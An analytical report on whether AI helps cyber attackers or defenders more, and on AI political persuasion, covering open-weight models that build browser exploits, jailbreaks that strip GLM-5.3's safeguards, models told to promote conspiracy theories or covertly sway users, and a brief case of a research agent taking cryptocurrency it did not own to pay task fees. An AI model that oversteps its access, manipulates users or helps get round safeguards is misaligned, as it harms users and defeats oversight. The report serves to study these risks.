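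In the paper's example, attackers exploit a flaw an average of 34 times before the defender patches it. Doubling the rates at which attackers gather and at which the defender finds and patches flaws makes that average infinite, even though AI has helped both sides by the same factor. The rate at which attackers finish and leave stays the same, so their net growth rate rises from 0.15 to 0.55. The defender's rate of discovery rises only from 0.25 to 0.5, which is now slower than the attackers' growth.

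A smaller speed-up would have helped the defender. With both sides 1.2 times as fast, the paper's formula gives an average of about 18 exploits per flaw, down from 34. The average falls because patching was only just keeping up with new flaws, so making it 20% faster doubles its spare capacity. The average returns to 34 when both sides are 1.5 times as fast and becomes infinite at about 1.7 times.

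The average can be infinite only because the model has an unlimited supply of attackers. In the paper's other version, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw and the average stays finite. Still, the example is a good reason to distrust any simple rule about equal improvements, because the same speed-up for both sides can help defenders or attackers depending on which part of the defense is slowest.

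### What differs between users of the same model

Two users of the same model can still differ in many ways that affect who wins, and some of these differences favor defenders. Inside its own network, a defender can use as much computing power as it can afford. An intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data to a machine elsewhere, and either could reveal the attack. Lohn points out that a defender could easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an intruder would risk detection by running the scan there or sending the software out. This advantage doesn't apply to open-source software, because attackers can study it on their own machines. The side with more computing power can then search it more thoroughly.

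Defenders also control the code and the network. They can refuse to use unreliable software, disconnect important machines and keep backups. They can slow an intruder down by requiring a person to approve any large transfer or deletion of files. Developers can prove mathematically that some software is secure, as long as certain assumptions hold, such as that the hardware works properly. Even a superhuman AI could not break such software while those assumptions held, though it could try to make them fail.

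Owners do not always know everything that is on their networks. Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. An AI model could help either an owner or an intruder find forgotten machines.

Attackers can usually tolerate more errors than defenders. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI lets the attacker make 1,000 attempts, the defender must cut the chance per attempt to about 0.1% to stay equally safe. A model may therefore be reliable enough for attack before it is reliable enough for defense. But failed attempts can reveal an attacker's methods, and defenders can share what they learn. Many attacks also require several steps to go right, so one mistake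 can ruin the operation.

A defender's mistakes can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines. Hospitals and power companies have good reason to test a patch before installing it, and they may not be able to restart their machines whenever an AI model recommends it. Attackers rarely face these delays because they rarely have to keep anything running. AI would reduce this disadvantage for defenders if it made patches more reliable or identified which ones were safe.

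A company or government agency may also need months to approve an AI product, while a criminal group can start using it the same day. Companies are often slow to install ordinary updates too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that very long delays in patching were fairly common. Since many attacks are already fast, Lohn suggests that defenders may have more room to speed up, especially in installing existing fixes.

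CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, says in its summary of Lohn's report that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do, but that this is far from guaranteed. According to the summary, it depends on whether AI reliably performs the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and whether defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws.

The prospects are worse for what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and little money for improvements. The paper points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's eventual defensive advantage arrives only if defenders increase their investment. In the 20-flaw example, if the defender keeps finding 5% of the flaws while the attacker's share rises to 99%, the defender has almost no chance of stopping an attack.

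Most poorly defended companies have not been worth an attacker's time, because there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled hackers. If AI agents can do the hackers' work cheaply, attacking a small company may become profitable even if it is no easier to break into. The company could download the same model to improve its defenses, but the paper predicts that many companies will invest more in security only after an attack seriously harms them.

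## What happened in cybersecurity when strong models spread

In April 2026, only Anthropic and a group of defenders it chose could use Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model able to build complete attacks on well-protected software. By the end of August, anyone could download a model nearly as good at this. The year is therefore a test of how wide access affects attack and defense, but only a partial one, because the best models stayed closed, which left some defenders with better tools than the public.

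### From a restricted model to an open one

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and link them into a complete working attack than about its skill at finding flaws.

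Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders the model first. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Anthropic says Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

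These numbers count the flaws that defenders found or fixed, but an attacker's chances depend on how many remain. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra searching can favor attackers until defenders have found nearly all the flaws. Nobody knows how close Glasswing brought any program to that point.

The defenders' head start lasted less than five months. On August 14 the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments, and that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model was so capable. Selected security companies had access during those two weeks. Z.ai then released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity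 Gains*.

In September Anthropic published a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Each model made 410 attempts to build a complete exploit for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could be due to chance. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives these counts and the results of a second test, in which the models tried to take control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of those tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months before announcing GLM-5.3, succeeded at none.

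Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that only vetted organizations can use. By Z.ai's figures, which Baptista and Chen reported at the launch, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, about level with Mythos 5's 83.8%. It scored 54.4% at turning flaws into attacks, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. So the public now had a model roughly as good as the restricted one from April, but vetted defenders had a better one by then.

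GLM-5.3's safeguards also did little to stop misuse. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

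Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from a finding that open models are dangerous. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar view of the model's ability, judging GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders.

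### How far open models lag

Several groups have estimated how many months open models trail closed ones at hacking. They find the closed model that a new open one matches and check how much older it is. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK's AI Security Institute published an estimate that month in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the research group Epoch AI published one in *Open-weight models* in October.

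| Evaluator | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, as AsiaOne reports | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and nobody defends them during the test.

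AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. In July, AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump Mythos Preview had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it on Anthropic's tests.

A lag of four to seven months is long for a browser maker that ships weekly updates but short for a hospital that needs months just to approve a new product. Defenders also cannot count on one developer's restraint to lengthen the lag, because several companies release strong open models. CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, another open model.

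Open models were cheaper to run. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker on that network, but a criminal choosing among thousands of poorly protected companies may not need the strongest model, and can make many more attempts for the same money with a cheaper one.

### Turning security fixes into attacks

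The patch gap is the time between when a software fix becomes public and when it reaches users. During that time, attackers can study the fix and target people who don't have it yet. This used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could do much of the work. The model built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and another 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish that code.

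In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open model could do the same. The Epoch AI team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when Mozilla released each version of Firefox, and up to 48 hours. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. No company providing access to the model blocked the work.

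The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, or about $17,000 for each version it attacked, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. But $1,000 is still the better guide to what each additional version would cost an attacker after the first few, and a criminal group could use one exploit on many people.

The six successes were not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder.

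Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded. Still, the same model broke one browser but not the other at similar expense, which fits Slayton's argument that the balance depends on who is defending what.

An open model broke six Firefox releases in a row, even though Mozilla was among the first defenders that Anthropic helped and had fixed hundreds of bugs with early access to a stronger model. This was partly because attackers could use each published fix to work out where to look.

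Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one release and ships in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from it has about five days to use the exploit, and longer against people who are slow to update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster, neither of which requires a better AI model.

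The team makes no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between offense and defense. This is sensible, since it worked out the cost of one kind of attack but not what Mozilla would have to spend to prevent it, and Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio requires both figures. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page and then use what was stolen.

### Black October

In October 2026 a run of disclosures and break-ins became known among security specialists as "Black October". The most alarming disclosure concerned PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using AI found two flaws in it that were about ten years old. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, and Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) together give the main dates:

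- **October 21:** Governments in Europe took websites offline. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws.
- **October 26:** The agency added the flaws to its list of those that attackers were using.
- **October 29:** This was the agency's deadline for civilian federal departments to fix their systems.

Attackers therefore needed at most five days to go from no known exploitation to confirmed attacks. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit, but defenders had not sped up. Yang thinks this imbalance could be temporary, because AI might eventually install urgent patches by itself without interrupting a website.

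Reuters surveyed 16 companies that investigate breaches, sell technology or insure against attacks. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at between 30% and 100%. The companies' data and interviews came from the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims of hacking, said it turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. On the same day, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The cloud security company Wiz later reported that requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled.

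Defenders described exhaustion in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026). Troy Bettencourt, who runs investigations at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said demand had grown by double digits in six weeks. Cases that once took one consultant now needed five to 20 people. If that is typical, the number of breaches understates how much defenders' work increased.

### What the October figures can prove

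The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, and Reuters cites experts who blame freely available agent software. But we can't observe what would have happened without GLM-5.3. Closed models and the software for running agents were also improving, so even if AI caused the increase, the release of this one open model may not have been the reason.

The range of 30% to 100% also mixes two comparisons. Some companies compared October with the same period in 2025, and others compared it with the rest of 2026. The second comparison may exaggerate AI's effect because ransomware gangs return in the fall from a summer lull, as one investigator told Sabin. The year-over-year comparison avoids that problem but still includes everything else that changed during the year.

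Most of the companies in the survey sell protection or help after an attack, so they gain business when customers fear attacks. Even honest counts can mislead if they measure worry rather than actual breaches. Wiz counted requests to investigate suspected breaches, which would rise after news about PHP even if the number of real breaches stayed the same. Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin told Sabin that her team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work.

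The number of victims turned away is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a company can handle 100 cases a month. If 101 victims call, it turns away one, and if 130 call, it turns away 30. A 29% rise in calls therefore increases rejections thirtyfold. Sygnia's rejections that day are good evidence that investigators had run out of capacity, but not that attacks had grown nearly as much as rejections.

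Disclosure counts are also hard to interpret because many disclosures come from defensive work. If defenders had never found the PHP flaws, there would have been fewer disclosures in October, but every website using the affected code would have remained vulnerable. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would produce this kind of surge if attackers and defenders both suddenly got better at searching a large stock of old flaws.

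Some events that people grouped under Black October were accidents rather than enemy attacks. Lake includes cases of human error and of AI agents doing things nobody had authorized. In one case, an agent that OpenAI was using for research took cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own to pay the fees for a coding task, though the tokens were on a test network and had little real value. Such accidents are a reason to worry about agents, but they are weak evidence of whether attackers have gained on defenders.

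Even a reliable count of breaches would not show whether equal gains for attackers and defenders cancel out, because breaches can multiply while defenders stop the same share of attacks, as in Yun and colleagues' example. The Reuters survey does not give the number of failed attacks, so it can't be used to calculate that share. AI probably raised the number of breaches in the short run, since the survey's findings agree across companies in several countries and Epoch AI demonstrated that an open model can do the work cheaply. This is much weaker evidence about where the balance between offense and defense will settle.

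### A contest on equal terms

An experiment can provide the comparison that was missing in October. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set AI agents against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams each had to protect a computer with known kinds of weaknesses while trying to break into the other team's identical computer. Each team had one agent attacking and another defending, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

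Defending agents had a higher success rate than attacking agents only when any fix counted as a success. Balassone and colleagues found that, across the 46 team entries, defending agents fixed at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. But a fix is of limited use if it shuts down the service or leaves another way in. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep their services fully available, and further to 15.2% when they also had to prevent any break-in. The difference between either of these rates and the attackers' 28.3% could be due to chance.

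Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favors attackers. It is better evidence that the answer depends on what counts as a successful defense. With only 46 entries, the experiment could easily miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference does not show that the two sides were equal. Under the strictest definition, a rough calculation puts the plausible difference between about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favor and 30 in the attackers' favor.

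Defending agents also had an advantage, because they had full control of their own machines while attacking agents started with only an address. Real defenders have this advantage too, but they may have thousands of machines to protect, and attacks can last longer than the 15 minutes of a match. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, long before Mythos Preview. Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing the target files. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt tools of this kind.

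The requirement to keep services running is the most useful part of the design. It more than halved the defenders' success rate, even though they had the same model as their opponents and full access to their own machines. Repeating the experiment with current models, larger networks and longer matches would show whether AI has become better at fixing flaws without breaking anything.

### Whether the warnings came true

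Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a few weeks before Black October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected such a release to lead to more incidents, but saw this as an acceleration of an existing trend. Others had predicted much worse. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

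Regardless of what happened in October, the argument has a weakness, because a calm September could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked. GLM-5.3 arrived after almost five months of repairs. A release in April would have given attackers the model before Glasswing's defenders had found their 10,000 vulnerabilities. A month is also a short time for criminals to build tools around a new model.

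By October 30 Lambert was more nervous but still largely stood by the argument. He wrote that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He distinguished technology companies having to work much harder, which he saw happening, from public infrastructure going down, which he did not. He took overworked investigators as a sign that the system was working. He also doubted that the Binance theft was much evidence of harm to society, since cryptocurrency companies have been losing money to hackers for years.

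The survey Reuters published a month later makes this view harder to accept in full. It found victims calling for help when nobody was free to answer, so the system was working less well than Lambert suggested. But the survey didn't show the collapse that the strongest warnings implied. Neither side had said in advance how many breaches would be disastrous or acceptable, so both can claim some support from the same month.

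Lambert also thinks open models provide balance between offense and defense. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defense that has worked once can be reused against millions of later attacks. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face shows what a defender can do with an open model, but few organizations have as many people who know how to use one. Some defenders who spoke to Sabin expect the present fight to last another 12 to 18 months, which is long enough for open models to catch up with today's best closed ones at least once more.

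## AI persuasion and counter-persuasion when both sides have the same models

In persuasion, an attack is an attempt to change people's beliefs in ways that go against their interests or the evidence. Defense means preventing or reversing that change. A propagandist can use a model to write a misleading message, and a fact-checker can use the same model to write the reply.

In persuasion, it can be hard to tell who is attacking. Two parties that argue honestly about housing policy are each trying to win over the other's voters, but neither is attacking. Even a misleading message may come from someone who sincerely believes it, so rivals can disagree about which of them is the defender. A successful attacker's gains are also less definite and lasting than captured territory, because a person can half believe a claim, or believe it for a week and then forget it.

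Persuasion also has no clear equivalent of a first strike. Unlike a surprise attack in war, a persuasive message leaves the rival's models, money and staff intact, so the rival can answer it the next day. The part of the theory that still applies is its comparison of the resources needed to shift a belief with those needed to prevent or undo the shift.

### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The average effect was about 9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Conversations were 41% to 52% more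 persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Of eight strategies, giving people a lot of information worked best, shifting their views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

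The experiments also suggest that persuasive skill spreads easily. A small open-weight model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a much larger one.

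Effects on voters are smaller in at least one country. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the models moved people toward the candidate they liked less in all three countries. Among more than 2,300 Americans, the shifts were between about two and four points, which is still more than video advertisements usually achieve. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

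The same model may not serve both sides equally well. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that gaps in models' knowledge can make their inaccuracies uneven, even when they are instructed to be truthful. Two campaigns using the same model could therefore differ in how often it produces inaccurate claims for them.

A campaign without AI would struggle to make up the difference by hiring talented people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

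The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had made things up.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories and out of them

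In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues published a result that seemed to favor defenders. They asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot answer each person's reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the drop in belief as large and durable, and the effect was still there two months later.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance.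 The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

Truth had some advantages that the averages don't show. Arguments against a theory shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one shifted only 7% by that much. Truth also had a larger advantage in what people were willing to post than in what they believed. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favor by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised it by at most 9 points, depending on the model. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a false claim after the first conversation.

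The largest advantage for truth came when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favor of conspiracy theories dropped to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not argue for it and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion, which fact-checkers would struggle to catch.

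Developers can build in such a limit, but most of the models tested lacked one. GPT-5.2 followed instructions to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Such a limit protects people only from those who use the model through its developer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the limit with further training, so equal access to open models would remove much of truth's advantage in these experiments.

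### Whether opposing messages cancel

If rivals have equally persuasive models, their messages might cancel out, as in the general argument that equal gains leave the balance unchanged. The closest test came at the end of Costello and colleagues' first experiment. After a model had argued people into a conspiracy theory, an AI told them in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and it rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before either conversation.

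The defense more than undid the attack, but under conditions that strongly favored it. The correction came immediately, reached everyone who had heard the falsehoods, and included an admission of deception, which a real propagandist would not provide.

Timing matters a good deal when those conditions are absent. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), a study that did not involve AI, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing political messages. Messages that arrived together canceled each other out. When they arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought the information through carefully gave more weight to what they had heard first.

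The effect of AI persuasion fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted people again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Suppose two opposing campaigns use the same model on one voter, the first ten months before an election and the second the day before. If the effects simply add up, the later campaign comes out about 11 points ahead. Each campaign would therefore want to speak last, whereas rivals in a war may hurry to strike first. The closest equivalent to a surprise attack is a false story released too late for anyone to answer.

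Two campaigns with equally persuasive models do not cancel out each other's effects if one reaches more people. Improving both models equally can increase the advantage of the campaign with the larger audience. Suppose a conversation with either campaign's model moves a person 10 points toward that campaign, and one campaign reaches 60% of the public while the other reaches 20%. The average shifts are 6 points and 2 points in opposite directions, so the net shift is 4 points. If both campaigns adopt a better model that doubles the effect of every conversation, the net shift doubles to 8 points.

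### Reach in ordinary use

In the experiments so far, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. David Rand, who worked on several of them, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

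Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income, the hidden persuasion would have produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have produced a shift of 21 points.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up, even though the team had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity was not the whole explanation, because the users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later received more than twice as many of the hidden arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. Passing remarks seem to be much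 less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Hidden persuasion also made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could push harder, but then more users would notice. A determined company may still be able to do more than the experiment suggests, because the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. A shift of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

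These results favor model holders that already have an audience. A small group with an open-weight model may argue as well as anyone, but it has to find people willing to listen. Advertising is one way to find them, but campaigns can use AI-generated ads unevenly even when the tools are open to all of them. In the 2026 US midterm elections, spending on these ads was more than 3,000 times as high as in the 2024 elections, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

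The parties seem to have judged the risks differently. In Axios's *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones, while some campaign operatives warned that voters might punish candidates who used deepfakes. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, hoping voters' worries would turn the technology into a liability. Republicans' greater use of AI therefore does not show that they were more persuasive. If the Democrats were right about a backlash, using AI less may even have helped them.

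The $187 million also measures what campaigns paid to show the ads. AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but campaigns still have to buy airtime, so a rich campaign keeps its advantage in reach. The count is probably incomplete as well. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 AI ads by early September from news reports, disclaimers and AI visuals. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. A campaign that used AI less conspicuously would be easier to miss, which could exaggerate the difference between the parties.

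### Warnings and AI advisers

A warning is probably the easiest defense to provide. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a persuasive model, some participants read that AI models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about half and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. Also telling people which way the model would argue gave no detectable further protection.

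If warnings halved the effect of every message in the earlier example, the net shift would fall from 4 points to 2. This would reduce the advantage of reaching a larger audience without anyone having to decide which campaign was honest. But the warnings would also weaken corrections, unless people resisted only the misleading messages.

There is some evidence that warnings weaken accurate corrections less. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, which still fell by 9 points. This warning was milder than Orchinik and Rand's because it did not say that the information might be biased. The estimate is also too uncertain to rule out that the warning cut the effect by about half. The value of warnings as a defense depends on whether they can weaken bad arguments without weakening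 good ones, which is still an open question.

A personal AI assistant could watch a conversation and warn the user when something looks wrong. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested this with 120 people who used a chatbot to help them make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In some cases the chatbot had a hidden goal, which it achieved 65.4% of the time when the user had no adviser. When a second model read the conversation and privately advised the user, this fell to 30.4%. The adviser was a weaker model than the manipulator, which suggests that defenders would not need the best AI.

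The adviser also raised false alarms. When the chatbot was honest, as it presumably is in most conversations, having an adviser made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision. When the chatbot was manipulative, the adviser prevented a bad outcome in 35% of conversations. If a wrong decision is equally harmful in both cases, the adviser does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. If falling for manipulation is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 2%. An adviser therefore makes more sense for decisions about large investments than for everyday questions.

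These figures may be too favorable, because the manipulator had no instructions to get past the adviser. A real attacker with the same assistant could test messages on it until one got through, as malware authors test their programs against antivirus software. Some of the false alarms did little damage, though. When an honest coding assistant had a good reason to ask for folder access, users with an adviser were less willing to grant it, but they typically offered something narrower, such as uploading specific files or pasting in the relevant text.

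People could also hear two models argue opposite sides. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), such debates helped human judges but not weaker AI models in the same role. This is a reason for an assistant to show its user both sides instead of settling the question alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reports that conversations with AI lowered belief in false claims but did not make people better at spotting new ones. Defenders would therefore have to keep providing these conversations as new false claims appear.

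### Whether persuasion could give one actor lasting control

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models leaders who need majority support and can pay to change public opinion. A single leader who is unsure which policy they will want later does best with an evenly divided public, because a small shift in opinion then produces a majority for either policy. When two opposed leaders take turns in power, each also has a reason to move opinion so far toward their own side that the other cannot afford to reverse it.

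In Kunievsky's model, moving twice as many people costs more than twice as much. Suppose that moving a share x of the public costs 100x² and that winning a decision is worth 1. A rival who considers only the current decision will then move at most 10% of the public, because moving 10% costs 100 × 0.1² = 1, which is all the decision is worth. So a leader with just over 60% support is safe. If the cost of persuasion falls to a quarter for both sides, the rival will move up to 20%, and the leader needs just over 70%.

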